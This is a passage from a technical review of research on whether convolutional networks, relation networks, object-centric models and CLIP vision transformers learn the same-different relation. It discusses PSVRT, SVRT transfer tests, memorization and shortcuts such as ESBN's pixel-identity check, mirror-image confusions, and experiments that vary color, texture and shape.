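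Quanta Magazine, in an article republished by Nautilus, reported that making the shapes larger or moving them farther apart sent accuracy "down, down, down", in Ricci's words. The paper supports only the claim about distance. Larger items had no visible effect, but larger images did, and items in larger images tend to lie farther apart. The article also reads as if the researchers had shown altered shapes to a trained network, but in PSVRT they trained a new network for every setting.

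### Counting patterns and positions

The item-size result is the most informative because item size adds by far the most variety. A 4×4 item can have 2¹⁶ = 65,536 patterns, and a 7×7 item can have 2⁴⁹, about 563 trillion. Twenty million images with two items each contain at most 40 million patterns, fewer than one in ten million of the possible 7×7 patterns. A network that memorized items would almost never recognize the items in the next image. Yet the CNNs learned about as well with 7×7 items as with 4×4 items, so they can't have been memorizing the items.

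The number of arrangements grows much more slowly than the number of patterns. Two 4×4 items can have about 1,400 different relative positions in a 30-pixel field, about 6,300 in a 60-pixel field and about 62,000 in a 180-pixel field. An increase of this size made most runs fail, while multiplying the number of patterns by more than eight billion had no visible effect. The difficulty evidently depended on the items' positions rather than their appearance. Kim and colleagues describe this as rote memorization of spatial arrangements.

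Larger fields also put the items farther apart, and Kim and colleagues did not vary distance and the number of arrangements separately. Distance itself may matter. The layer sizes they give imply that a unit at the end of the convolutional part receives input from a window of 48 by 48 pixels. Both items fit into one such window in a 30-pixel field, but usually not in a 180-pixel field. The network can then combine information about them only in the fully connected layers that follow, which do not apply the same weights at every position.

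They considered whether pooling, which shrinks the image between layers, loses too much spatial detail. They rejected this explanation because accuracy was highest in the smallest fields, where items lie closest together, and because networks given each object separately performed almost as well in larger fields.

### Subtraction templates

To explain the pattern, Kim and colleagues proposed that CNNs learn "subtraction templates". A subtraction template is a filter with one positive region and one negative region. Take one whose regions lie 20 pixels apart, side by side:

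1. If two identical items fall into the two regions, the positive and negative contributions cancel, and the response is zero.
2. If two different items fall into them, something is usually left over, which is evidence for "different".
3. If two identical items stand 25 pixels apart, at least one of them misses its region and nothing cancels. The network needs another template for this arrangement.

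The same template works for any pattern, so larger items don't require additional templates, but each new arrangement does. Matching items cancel as they do with the antiparallel weights of the theoretical network. A template is not enough by itself, because its response is also zero when both regions are blank. The network also needs a signal that both regions contain items, which parallel weights could provide.

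A network built from such templates does compare objects, and it would handle patterns it had never seen. But if the templates cover only the arrangements in the training images, they are still a shortcut in the sense used here, because the network would fail on a matching pair in a different arrangement.

The evidence for templates is indirect. Kim and colleagues inferred them from learning curves and did not look for them in the weights. Stabinger and colleagues object that Kim's group never explained the hypothesis in detail. Tong and Pehlevan later found opposite weights at pairs of locations, but in a network without convolutional filters.

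One result also contradicts the hypothesis. Kim and colleagues argue that one template can serve for any number of items, because an image is "same" as soon as two of them match. Extra items should then make almost no difference, but learning scores fell as the number of items rose from two to six. The paper describes both item number and item size as having "comparatively weak effects", which is accurate for item size but understates the effect of item number. One possible reason is that six items form 15 pairs, and the network answers wrongly on a "different" image if it mistakes any one of those pairs for a match.

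Such mistakes are likely if the comparison is coarse. Stabinger and colleagues point out that PSVRT does not equalize the number of white pixels across items, so a network can often tell two items apart by their totals. Two random 4×4 items have equal totals about 14% of the time. A network that compared only totals, like the four-unit network from the theory, and answered "same" whenever they matched would be right on all "same" images and 86% of "different" ones, or 93% overall. With 7×7 items, it would reach 96%.

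This pixel-total rule gets slightly better as items grow, so the flat result for item size doesn't show whether the CNNs used it or a full comparison. In the easiest settings they probably used a finer comparison, because a learning score of about 0.95, averaged over a whole run, is higher than pixel totals allow with 4×4 items. With six different items, about two of the 15 pairs would have equal totals by chance, so the rule would almost always answer "same". A partly coarse comparison would explain why item number mattered and item size didn't, although nobody has tested this on these networks. Stabinger and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with matched totals.

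A cruder rule sums the whole image, without comparing the items, and answers "same" when the sum is far from zero. This works because PSVRT codes white as 1, black as −1 and the background as 0, so the sum varies more for "same" pairs than for "different" ones, as it does for the random symbols in the theory. With two 4×4 items, the rule is right about 62% of the time. That exceeds the 55% accuracy at which Kim and colleagues counted a run as having learned, though the high average scores show that most such runs did much better.

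### Memorized objects

PSVRT had too many possible items for a network to memorize. Kim and colleagues also tested a relation network on a very small set of objects, which it does seem to have memorized. A relation network adds an explicit pairing step to a CNN. The CNN turns the image into a grid of features, a second network processes every pair of grid locations, and a third turns the sum of the results into an answer. This design had beaten an ordinary CNN at answering questions about simple geometric scenes.

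The objects in those scenes come in six colors and two shapes, which makes twelve combinations. Kim and colleagues trained the relation network to say whether two objects matched in both color and shape, but left one combination out of training. They then tested it on images containing the missing combination, and repeated this for all twelve. When the missing object was a cyan square, for example, the training images still included cyan circles and green squares. The network's training accuracy passed 80% within 50,000 examples and rose to around 90%. On images with the missing combination, its average accuracy stayed at chance.

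Eleven objects form only 11 matching pairs and 55 non-matching ones, few enough for a network to store. The relation network's chance performance also suggests that it had learned about particular combinations, not about color or shape separately, because a network that compared only one of these would have scored above chance. A network that compared only colors would correctly call two cyan squares "same" and would go wrong only when a cyan square appeared with a cyan circle, one of eleven possible partners. If all partners were equally common, it would be right about 95% of the time on the missing combination. A network that compared only shapes would be right about 77% of the time.

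The average accuracy does not show how the network failed. It would be 50% whether the network guessed at random or answered "different" whenever it was shown an unfamiliar object.

The relation network also had trouble with larger PSVRT fields, and at 180 pixels it did not learn in any run. It struggled even though it applies the same comparison to every pair of locations and so should not need a separate template for each arrangement. Kim and colleagues explain that its "objects" are only grid locations, whose features may mix two items, include part of one or contain only background.

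Stabinger, Peer and Rodríguez-Sánchez (2021), in *Arguments for the Unsuitability of Convolutional Neural Networks for Non–Local Tasks*, studied a case between these extremes. Each image held three 3×3 patches, each with only 512 possible patterns, and a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet was trained to detect whether two of the patches were identical. With 50,000 training images, the network overfitted from the start and reached about 60% accuracy on validation images. It needed about three million training images to reach 98%.

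The evidence doesn't establish their conclusion that the network solves the task mainly by memorization. Overfitting on 50,000 images shows that the network memorized those images, but not what it did after three million. By then it had been shown each possible pair of patterns dozens of times, so it could have stored the pairs or learned to compare them. The 98% result doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, because they didn't keep the validation images separate from the training images.

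Their theoretical argument, by contrast, is about positions. They estimate how large a network must be to find repeated patches by sorting them. A 224-pixel image holds at most 784 non-overlapping patches of 8×8 pixels, and a network that can already locate the patches needs about 18 million parameters to sort them. A network that cannot locate them has to treat all 46,656 possible positions as candidates, which takes about 65 billion parameters. These figures apply to one method and to a task with many patches, so they don't set a limit for every network. But they show why uncertainty about where the objects are can require a much larger network than uncertainty about what they look like.

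### Checkerboards seen from different angles

Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment as evidence of rote memorization. In *Evaluation of Deep Learning on an Abstract Image Classification Dataset*, Stabinger and Rodríguez-Sánchez (2017) rendered pairs of checkerboards with red pawns. They trained three CNNs (AlexNet, VGG16 and GoogLeNet) to detect whether the pawns stood on the same squares of both boards. Each version had 20,000 training images and 1,000 test images. The table gives the range of accuracy across the three networks.

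| View | Ten pawns out of place | One pawn out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed camera and boards | 0.99–1.00 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Camera shifts, boards keep their relative position | 0.99 | 0.90–0.98 |
| Boards placed at random | 0.80–0.95 | 0.54–0.86 |
| Camera moves around the boards | 0.54–0.64 | 0.50–0.54 |

Each figure is the best of up to 120 evaluations during training. Stabinger and Rodríguez-Sánchez calculate that guessing would yield about 0.54 by this method, so in the last row only VGG16 did better than chance, and only when many pawns were out of place. The images VGG16 got right mostly showed the boards from above with little rotation.

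With a fixed camera, each square always occupies the same pixels, so the network can learn to map directly between 64 pairs of fixed places, much like a set of subtraction templates for a single arrangement. Accuracy fell as that regularity disappeared, which fits with the network having memorized positions.

Moving the camera around the boards adds arrangements, but it also changes the boards' apparent shape and size, and the network has to work out which square each pawn stands on before it can compare anything. The failure may therefore come partly from perception and partly from having only 20,000 training images. Kim and colleagues avoided three-dimensional rotation in PSVRT because its effect is hard to quantify.

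A second task on the same kind of board supports the same conclusion. The networks had to classify whether the pawns on a single board were arranged symmetrically, which requires comparing the board's two halves. With the moving camera and ten misplaced pawns, they scored 0.75 to 0.85, well above their scores for comparing two boards. Stabinger and Rodríguez-Sánchez suggest that symmetry is easier because there are half as many squares to compare and they are closer together.

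### Difficulty and mechanism

The order of training also mattered. Stabinger and Rodríguez-Sánchez trained each network on easy versions first and carried its weights over to harder ones. Without this step, GoogLeNet stayed at chance on boards placed at random, but with it the network reached 0.86 even when only one pawn was out of place. A failure to learn can thus result from the order of training as much as from the rule being learned.

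The PSVRT experiments provide similar evidence. At some settings, some of the ten runs learned the task and others never did, although all used the same architecture and image generator, with different random initial weights and images. The architecture could therefore represent a solution, but training often failed to find it. This weakens the inference that Kim and colleagues started from, because a general comparison might be possible for the network but harder to learn from large images. Performance on the spatial task shows that the network could locate the items in those images, but that task can be solved from rough positions alone, without carrying the details of each pattern to the layer that makes the comparison.

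In a related objection, Funke and colleagues argued in 2021 that one task can be harder to learn than another even if trained networks solve both in the same way, and that small changes to the architecture or learning algorithm can greatly alter the difficulty. They also note that same–different tasks might be harder for the human visual system to learn too. Adults' quick success can't rule this out, because they come to the experiment with a lifetime of visual experience. Their pretrained ResNet-50, which has no feedback connections, passed every SVRT problem, so the low scores of small CNNs don't reflect a limit of all networks without feedback.

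More recent work shows that even the small CNNs could do better. Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, replicated Kim and colleagues' networks with two, four and six convolutional layers and trained them on ten same–different tasks with different kinds of shapes. With ordinary training, accuracy stayed near chance on almost all of the tasks. When they changed only the training algorithm, the six-layer network became almost perfect on new images from all ten. In Tong and Pehlevan's PSVRT experiments, too, larger images were a problem only for lazy networks.

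Learning curves measure how easily training finds a solution, but they don't show what the solution is. A CNN that learns PSVRT in a large field might contain thousands of templates or one general comparison. Testing the trained network on new arrangements could have helped to distinguish these. For example, it could be trained on fields where items are never more than 30 pixels apart, then tested with items 40 pixels apart. Kim and colleagues deliberately asked a different question and trained a new network for each setting, so their PSVRT results don't show how far any one network could generalize.

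## Tests on unfamiliar kinds of image

A test on unfamiliar images is informative only if the network already does well on familiar ones. By 2021, two groups had trained CNNs that did well on familiar images. Funke and colleagues used 28,000 images to train a pretrained ResNet-50, which solved every same–different problem in SVRT. With 1,000 training images, the network did worse on the same–different problems than on the spatial ones.

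Messina, Amato and colleagues (2021), in *Solving the same-different task with convolutional neural networks*, did without pretraining. They gave each network 400,000 training images per problem and tested it on 100,000 new images from the same program. The table compares the accuracy of two families of CNN with that of the people in the original SVRT study. (A DenseNet resembles a ResNet but passes the output of each layer on to many later ones.)

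| SVRT problem | ResNets | DenseNets | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (shifted copy) | 98.2–99.2% | 99.5–99.6% | 98% |
| 5 (two matching pairs) | 96.0–99.9% | 98.2–99.3% | 90% |
| 20 (mirrored copy) | 93.8–95.8% | 94.2–94.3% | 98% |
| 21 (rotated and resized copy) | 91.1–96.9% | 95.1–97.5% | 83% |

Older CNNs did much worse, and whether they learned at all depended on small details. AlexNet stayed at 50% accuracy on problem 1 until Messina and colleagues rescaled the pixel values, then reached 80%. The amount of training data also matters. When Tartaglini and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on only 6,400 images of such curves, its training error fell almost to zero, but it scored 49.8% on new curves.

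Messina and colleagues also tested networks on SVRT problems they had not been trained on. Some of the low scores are about what a network would get by correctly applying the rule it was trained on. Networks trained on problem 1, for example, scored 51% to 53% on problem 21. A rotated copy does not count as "same" under problem 1, so a network that applied problem 1's rule exactly would classify every pair in problem 21 as "different" and score 50%.

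The high scores of networks trained on problem 21 are more troubling. They scored 88% to 97% on problem 20, where the copies are mirrored. Rotating and resizing an irregular curve never produces its mirror image, so a network that followed the rule of problem 21 should again score about 50%. These networks evidently accepted mirror images as matches. Training had not taught them otherwise, because the "different" pairs were unrelated curves. They had learned a looser comparison than the rule required, and their scores on familiar images did not reveal this.

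### Nine new image sets

Puebla and Bowers (2022), in *Can deep convolutional neural networks support relational reasoning in the same-different task?*, tested whether such networks had learned the same-different relation or something tied to the look of the training images. They trained networks on 28,000 images from problem 1 and tested them on nine new sets that follow the same rule. Their main network was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, and they also tested a relation network, which adds a pairing step to the CNN. They trained ten copies of each model and tested every copy on 5,600 images per set.

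They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a network gives a randomly chosen "same" image a higher "same" score than a randomly chosen "different" image. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUC requires no fixed cutoff between the two answers, so it doesn't change if all of a network's scores shift up or down together on new images. (This AUC is unrelated to the area under the learning curve in the PSVRT experiments.)

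Puebla and Bowers call an AUC of 0.9 or more "outstanding", 0.8 to 0.9 "excellent", 0.7 to 0.8 "acceptable" and anything lower "poor". These labels are generous, because if the scores in both categories follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.9 corresponds to 82% accuracy at the best cutoff, and an AUC of 0.7 to only 64%.

Every model had an AUC above 0.9 on new images of the kind used in training. The table shows the AUC on the other sets. Its last column comes from a second experiment, described below, with more varied training images.

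| Image set | What is new | ResNet-50 | Relation network | Relation network, varied training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular | uneven polygons | above 0.8 | above 0.8 | above 0.8 |
| Regular | regular polygons | above 0.8 | above 0.8 | above 0.8 |
| Open | polygons with one side missing | above 0.8 | above 0.8 | above 0.8 |
| Wider line | lines two pixels wide | 0.7–0.8 | above 0.8 | above 0.8 |
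| Scrambled | "different" pairs: a polygon and a broken-up version of it | 0.7–0.8 | above 0.8 | above 0.8 |
| Random color | one random line color per image | below 0.7 | below 0.7 | above 0.8 |
| Filled | solid black shapes | below 0.7 | 0.7–0.8 | above 0.8 |
| Lines | bent lines; "different" pairs are mirror images | below 0.7 | below 0.7 | below 0.7 |
| Arrows | arrows; "different" pairs have reversed heads | below 0.7 | below 0.7 | about 0.7 |

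The ResNet-50 did well when the new shapes were thin black outlines like those in training. Doubling the line width lowered its performance. ResNets with 18 to 152 layers showed the same overall pattern, and pretraining on sketches instead of photographs made little difference. Puebla and Bowers conclude that these networks had not learned an abstract relation.

The result is clearest for color. Both objects in a random-color image have the same color, so color doesn't help determine the answer, and a person would ignore it. A ResNet-50 that depends on black lines has learned something narrower than the rule, but it may still compare the two objects, using features that respond properly only to black lines.

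Six of the sets change only what the shapes look like. In the scrambled, lines and arrows sets, the "different" pairs are also much harder to tell apart, because the second object consists of nearly the same parts as the first. The training images contain no such near matches. A network that compares shapes coarsely, like those that classified mirror images as "same", could therefore handle a new drawing style and still fail on lines and arrows.

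### More varied training and a second task

Puebla and Bowers then tested whether the training images had been too uniform. In leave-one-out training, they trained each network on the SVRT images and eight of the nine new sets, then tested it on the remaining set. This helped all the models. The relation network now exceeded 0.8 on random color even though no other set varies the color, so more varied shapes had made it less dependent on black lines. None of the models did well on the lines set, and all were close to 0.7 on arrows. The deeper ResNet-152 did worse overall than the ResNet-50.

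A network might also fail on a new kind of image because it has never had to process one. Puebla and Bowers therefore added a second task, judging whether the lower object lay to the left or right of the upper one. They trained the networks on this task with all ten kinds of image, but on the same–different task with only the SVRT images. The networks learned to judge position almost perfectly on all ten kinds. On the same–different task, the ResNet-50 now did poorly only on lines and arrows, and the relation network only on arrows.

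The position task gives no information about which pairs match, but it raised the ResNet-50's performance on filled and colored shapes above the "poor" range. At least part of the original failure on these sets must therefore have come from how the network processed the images. The network's existing method of comparison worked on these sets once its features represented the images well enough.

Exposure to the images was not enough by itself. In another version, the second task was to identify which of the ten sets an image belonged to. The networks learned this well, but their same–different scores were lower than with the position task, and the relation network exceeded 0.8 only on the SVRT images. A plausible reason is that a network must find both objects, whatever their style, to do the position task, whereas attending to style helps it identify the set.

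Finally, Puebla and Bowers combined the two methods, so that only the same–different answers for the test set were missing from training. All models remained poor on lines and reached only 0.7 to 0.8 on arrows and scrambled shapes. Puebla and Bowers argue that near-perfect position scores show that the networks could process these images. But a network can judge position by locating the objects roughly, without registering which way an arrowhead points. The failures on lines and arrows could therefore still be failures of perception.

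They reached similar conclusions when they tested their broadly trained networks on four more image sets and when they gave a network each object in a separate image.

### Twenty training shapes

A network can fail to generalize even to images in the same drawing style if its training images contain few distinct objects. For *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* (2023), Baker, Garrigan and colleagues generated only 20 rounded, irregular outlines. From these they made 10,000 "same" and 10,000 "different" images, varying the position and size of each object, and used 80% for training. The validation images contained the same 20 outlines.

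AlexNet, pretrained on ImageNet, reached 54.4% on the validation images when only the connections to the output layer were updated, and 82.2% when the whole network was updated. (The paper's abstract gives the 82.2% for the first method, but the results section clearly gives it for the second.) The pretrained features alone were therefore of little use for the task.

Baker and colleagues then tested the fully trained AlexNet on new outlines from the same generator, and its accuracy fell to 58%. On pairs of rectangles, which count as "same" if they have the same proportions, it scored 50% because it answered "same" every time. Each test had only 60 images, so the 58% is statistically compatible with guessing, but the drop from 82% is too large to attribute to chance.

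The obvious explanation is that AlexNet memorized the objects. Twenty outlines form only 190 different pairs, and each pair appeared about 40 times in training. Baker and colleagues suggest that the network had learned which local features occur together in particular pairs. The relation network that Kim and colleagues trained on eleven objects failed in a similar way.

The ResNet-50 results, 45% on new outlines and 50% on rectangles, show little about generalization because the network reached only 56.0% on the validation images after 70 passes through the training set. Baker and colleagues suspect that it did poorly because it lacked the fully connected layers that help AlexNet relate distant parts of an image. But Tartaglini and colleagues added only a single output layer to a ResNet-50 with the same kind of pretraining, and it reached 84.8% on new squiggles after training on 6,400 images.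 The low validation score probably has more to do with the training settings or the small number of shapes than with the missing layers.

Baker and colleagues also gave the task to six undergraduates who didn't know its purpose. The students saw each image for half a second and had to work out the two categories from feedback. They were about 90% accurate after the first 50 images, and their accuracy did not drop significantly on new outlines or rectangles. Six people is a small sample, but the difference from AlexNet is large.

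### Models that separate the objects

Some researchers hoped that networks would generalize better if they first divided an image into objects. Puebla and Bowers tested several of these object-centric models, first in a two-page study, *The role of object-centric representations, guided attention, and external memory* (2023), and then in a larger one, *Visual Reasoning in Object-Centric Deep Neural Networks* (2024). They trained every model on SVRT shapes, aiming for 99% accuracy on familiar images, and then tested each one on 13 unfamiliar sets, the nine above and the four from their earlier follow-up.

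The models find objects in different ways. GAMR attends to one location after another and stores what it finds in memory. OCRA takes a series of glimpses and reconstructs the image from them. OCRAbs and SA-RN use slot attention, in which a fixed number of slots compete to account for different parts of the image. RViT applies a vision transformer repeatedly. Puebla and Bowers also included a ViT pretrained with CLIP and, as a baseline, a ResNet-50.

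The larger study had a second task, match-to-sample, in which the network chooses which of two shapes at the bottom of the image matches the one at the top. The table gives average accuracy on the 13 unfamiliar sets.

| Model | Same–different | Match-to-sample |
|---|---|---|
| GAMR | 79.8% | 81.2% |
| OCRA | 75.9% | 86.4% |
| OCRAbs | 73.9% | 83.4% |
| CLIP ViT | 72.7% | 72.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 68.9% | 65.1% |
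| RViT | 67.5% | 81.7% |
| SA-RN | 67.2% | 81.7% |

In the same–different task, some models that separate the objects scored up to 11 points higher than the ResNet-50, while others did no better than it. Puebla and Bowers estimated which pixels influenced each answer. The ResNet-50 used pixels from across the whole image, while most object-centric models used mainly those on the objects. So these models could find the objects in unfamiliar images and still misjudge whether they matched. GAMR, the best model overall, was least accurate on filled shapes, which the CLIP ViT handled well.

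Match-to-sample results hint at why some models failed. A network can solve match-to-sample by picking the more similar of two candidates, but the same–different task also requires a cutoff for how similar two objects must be to count as "same". RViT and SA-RN scored 14 points higher on match-to-sample, so they may have had a usable measure of similarity but a cutoff that didn't suit the new images. This explanation doesn't fit the ResNet-50 and the CLIP ViT, which scored no higher on match-to-sample. The comparison is imperfect because Puebla and Bowers trained separate networks for the two tasks and confined the shapes in match-to-sample to three fixed areas.

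In a harder set of tasks, the network had to compare one pair's relation with another's. RViT and SA-RN never learned these tasks, even on familiar images. GAMR and the CLIP ViT did, and averaged 69% to 72% on the unfamiliar sets.

### A shortcut that passes every test

The Emergent Symbol Binding Network (ESBN) had a shortcut that tests on new shapes could not reveal. It receives the two objects as separate images, one after the other, and compares its internal codes for them. Its developers had reported almost perfect generalization to new icons. In the 2023 study it performed at chance, even on the images it was trained on, and Puebla and Bowers found the reason in the larger study.

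ESBN learned the task within 20 passes through the training set when each SVRT shape was centered in its own image. It then generalized perfectly to all the unfamiliar sets, including lines and arrows. When it was trained with the shapes in random positions, it never learned the task.

In the centered version, matching shapes produce identical images, so the network only has to check whether the two images are identical. Puebla and Bowers confirmed this with pairs of random-noise images. ESBN put the probability of "same" close to 1 for identical pairs, but the probability fell almost to 0 when they inverted a single pixel in one image. Training had also barely changed the part of the network that encodes images, so the initial random encoder was sufficient.

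This rule is correct for centered objects, whatever their shape or drawing style. It fails only when a matching object moves. The 13 sets all varied the objects' appearance, so perfect scores on them could not rule out a shortcut that depended on position.

### From photographs to squiggles and back

Tartaglini and colleagues reported much better generalization than Puebla and Bowers did, but only for some combinations of pretraining and training images. They used four kinds of object: SVRT-style curves (which they call squiggles), handwritten characters, the colored and textured shapes described earlier, and photographs of objects on a white background. They trained networks on each kind and tested them on all four, always with objects not in the training set.

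The table gives the results for networks with CLIP pretraining. Each entry is the median accuracy of five training runs, with the median AUC in parentheses.

| Network and training set | Squiggles | Characters | Shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, squiggles | 99.6% (1.00) | 97.7% (1.00) | 99.1% (1.00) | 96.7% (1.00) |
| ViT, characters | 55.3% (0.93) | 99.4% (1.00) | 99.6% (1.00) | 91.2% (1.00) |
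| ViT, shapes | 50.0% (0.62) | 55.4% (0.91) | 100% (1.00) | 100% (1.00) |
| ViT, photographs | 50.0% (0.63) | 68.0% (0.93) | 99.8% (1.00) | 100% (1.00) |
| ResNet-50, squiggles | 97.7% (0.99) | 82.9% (0.95) | 86.9% (0.93) | 82.0% (0.86) |
| ResNet-50, characters | 82.1% (0.96) | 97.4% (0.99) | 92.8% (0.96) | 91.8% (0.97) |
| ResNet-50, shapes | 56.0% (0.80) | 78.1% (0.91) | 98.1% (1.00) | 96.1% (0.99) |
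| ResNet-50, photographs | 50.1% (0.83) | 59.3% (0.94) | 93.4% (0.99) | 97.3% (0.99) |

The ViT trained on photographs was perfect on new photographs but at chance on squiggles. The ViT trained on squiggles averaged 97.8% on the other three sets. Squiggles have no color or texture, so a network trained on them has to use shape, which also differs between photographs. A network trained on photographs can rely on color or texture, which are useless for squiggles. The asymmetry is consistent with this explanation, which other tests examine directly by varying color, texture and shape separately.

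Good generalization also depended on CLIP pretraining. A squiggle-trained ViT with ImageNet pretraining scored 95.4% on squiggles but only 58% to 66% on the other sets. Even with CLIP, one of the five squiggle-trained ViTs did much worse than the others on all three unfamiliar sets, which the medians don't show. According to Tartaglini and colleagues, the runs differed only in the order of the training images. The images alone therefore don't determine which rule a network learns.

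As a harder test, they used their 1,024 rendered table scenes, in which no two objects match pixel for pixel. CLIP ViTs scored 80% to 90% on these scenes without further training, so they can't have relied on exact pixel matches. The CLIP ResNets did not generalize reliably. But the objects also differ in color and texture, and even ViTs trained on photographs did well, so a high score doesn't establish that a network compares shapes.

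### When the cutoff is wrong

A network with 50% accuracy may be unable to distinguish "same" from "different" images at all. It may also rank them fairly well but give one answer for every image because all its scores fall on one side of the cutoff. The AUC values in the table can distinguish these cases.

The ViT trained on characters scored only 55.3% on squiggles, but its AUC was 0.93. Under the bell-curve assumption used above, a better cutoff would raise its accuracy to about 85%, so most of its apparent failure comes from the cutoff. The ViT trained on photographs could barely distinguish matching squiggles from different ones. Its AUC was 0.63, and even the best cutoff would give an accuracy of only about 59%.

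The ResNet-50 trained on photographs also scored 50% on squiggles, but its AUC was 0.83, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 75%. Judged by AUC, it distinguished same from different squiggles much better than the ViT, despite their equal accuracy. The ViT did better almost everywhere else in the table.

This objection applies to the accuracies in Puebla and Bowers's 2024 study, but not to their 2022 results, which are AUC values. A wrong cutoff is still a limitation, since a network that needs a new cutoff for every kind of image can't classify unfamiliar images by itself. But it is much easier to fix than the lack of any comparison.

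### Near matches and mirror images

Tartaglini and colleagues also ran their squiggle-trained CLIP ViT on the image sets from Bristol. On seven of the nine original sets, including random color and filled shapes, its AUC was at or close to 1. It failed on the lines and arrows sets. It classified every image in the lines set as "same", and its AUC there was below 0.5.

The "different" objects in the lines set are mirror images of each other, so Tartaglini and colleagues tested whether the network treats mirror images as the same. They made new versions of their own sets in which each "different" pair was an object and its mirror image. Accuracy fell from 99.6% to 77.1% on squiggles, from 97.7% to 51.6% on characters and from 96.7% to 51.8% on photographs, because the network classified most mirrored pairs as "same". Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that pretraining is responsible, since it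 often includes flipped copies of the same picture. The networks of Messina and colleagues had no pretraining and also classified mirror images as "same", so training on "different" pairs of unrelated objects may be enough to cause this.

The network also did poorly on the four further sets, which include rectangles that differ slightly in width or height and straight lines that differ only in length. It classified almost all of these images as "same". Tartaglini and colleagues explain this by a "fuzzy" comparison, in which the network answers "same" whenever two objects are similar enough. As evidence, they found that the network's internal codes for different objects were more similar in all four sets and the lines set than in any set where the network succeeded. Arrows were an exception, perhaps because the parts lie so close together that the network has trouble separating the objects.

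Tartaglini and colleagues attribute the errors to a similarity cutoff that was too low for these sets. This can be only part of the explanation, because no cutoff would have worked well for rectangles and straight lines, where the AUC was just slightly above 0.5. The similarity measure must be too coarse to register small differences in size or proportion. This coarseness probably helps with the rendered scenes.

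Puebla and Bowers (2024) write that their results "cast serious doubts" on the claim that CLIP ViTs learn a generalizable relation. They objected that Tartaglini and colleagues had tested only nine of the 13 sets, but a later version of Tartaglini and colleagues' paper includes all 13. The two papers' measurements now largely agree. Puebla and Bowers found that the CLIP ViT fell short on seven sets, and Tartaglini and colleagues found clear weaknesses on six. Puebla and Bowers report an average of 72.7%, which is about what a network would get if it scored 99% on six sets and 50% on seven.

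Researchers still disagree about how to describe a network that handles new colors, fills and solid objects but accepts near matches and mirror images as the same. Its rule is a shortcut under the definition of "same" in SVRT problem 1, but it does compare the two objects and is far more general than a list of memorized objects.

### What caused a failure

Networks can get similarly low scores on rectangles for very different reasons. AlexNet called all of its rectangle images "same", and the CLIP ViT called almost all of its rectangle images "same". AlexNet had probably memorized features of 20 outlines, while the CLIP ViT had learned a comparison that worked on photographs and handwritten characters.

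The direction of the errors narrows the possible explanations somewhat. Nearly all of the CLIP ViT's errors were "different" pairs that it called "same", as expected from a coarse comparison. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on squiggles mostly made the opposite error on colored shapes and photographs, calling matching pairs "different". Coarseness alone wouldn't cause that, since even a coarse comparison should match identical objects. Color and texture may have disturbed features learned from thin outlines, so that an object's position or surroundings affected how the network encoded it.

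It is hard to rule out poor perception as the cause of a failure, but sometimes there is evidence against it. When Tartaglini and colleagues left a pretrained CLIP ViT unchanged and trained only a new output layer on squiggles, it reached 81.9% accuracy on new squiggles, so the pretrained network already encoded a good deal of information about thin outlines. The CLIP ViT trained on photographs therefore failed on squiggles either because that training removed some of this information or because the rule it learned didn't use it.

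Failures on unfamiliar images also don't prove that a network lacks the concept, as Funke and colleagues note about their closed-outline network.

### Models that take images and text

The networks in these tests are image classifiers that researchers trained specifically to answer "same" or "different". Some newer work studies general models that take both images and text. Minegishi and colleagues tested such models on patterns in 2026, and *Same or Not?* (2025) is about improving their visual perception. A user can ask these models the question in words, without first training them on same–different images. Because there is no narrow set of training images for the test images to differ from, the scores of classifiers trained on squiggles or photographs are a poor guide to how well current multimodal models do.

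## Image edits that change one property at a time

The scores of AlexNet and the CLIP ViT on rectangles don't show which property misled either network. An edit that changes a single property can. The effect of color, for example, is a simple difference. With everything else held fixed, it is

P("same" | colors match) − P("same" | colors differ).

Changing whether two objects match in color always changes the answer of a network that compares only color. If the network correctly compares color, texture and shape, its answer changes only when texture and shape already match. A single edit therefore can't always distinguish these networks, so researchers have to test every combination of properties.

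### Color, grayscale and silhouettes

Tartaglini and colleagues made two more versions of their set of colored, textured shapes. In the grayscale version, the objects keep their texture but lose their color. In the masked version, one flat gray covers each object, so only its outline remains. They trained networks on one version and tested them on all three.

A ViT trained from scratch on colored shapes scored 92.9% on new colored shapes, 66.2% on grayscale shapes and 62.6% on masked ones. Tartaglini and colleagues conclude that it had learned to compare only color. Grayscale images still carry some information about color, since yellow turns into a lighter gray than dark blue. This may be why the ViT stayed above chance on grayscale shapes.

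Tartaglini and colleagues sampled the objects for each version separately, so the versions are not edits of the same individual images. The comparison averages over thousands of images, however, and a drop of 27 points is far too large to be sampling error. A bigger limitation is that the set contains only 16 outlines, so masking reduces its many objects to 16 silhouettes. These form 16 matching pairs and 120 non-matching ones, and a network trained on masked shapes could memorize all of these pairs.

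Photographs have many more outlines. A CLIP ViT trained on color photographs scored 100% on new ones and 83.7% on masked ones. An ImageNet-pretrained ViT's accuracy fell from 100% to 71.8%. These drops support the earlier explanation that photograph-trained ViTs failed on squiggles because they relied partly on color or texture. The CLIP ResNet-50's accuracy fell only from 97.3% to 94.3%.

### Eight kinds of pair

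Tartaglini and colleagues then let color, texture and shape match or differ independently, which gives 2³ = 8 kinds of pair. They made 6,400 images of each kind, all in color, and counted how often each network answered "same". The table shows the percentage of "same" answers expected from pure matchers and measured for three ViTs. The measured figures are medians of five training runs.

| Properties that match | Pure color matcher | Pure texture matcher | Pure shape matcher | ViT from scratch, colored shapes | CLIP ViT, colored shapes | CLIP ViT, masked shapes |
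|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Shape | 0 | 0 | 100 | 15 | 1 | 4 |
| Texture | 0 | 100 | 0 | 17 | 3 | 0 |
| Texture and shape | 0 | 100 | 100 | 16 | 9 | 24 |
| Color | 100 | 0 | 0 | 86 | 12 | 0 |
| Color and shape | 100 | 0 | 100 | 87 | 41 | 47 |
| Color and texture | 100 | 100 | 0 | 96 | 89 | 2 |
| All three | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 100 |

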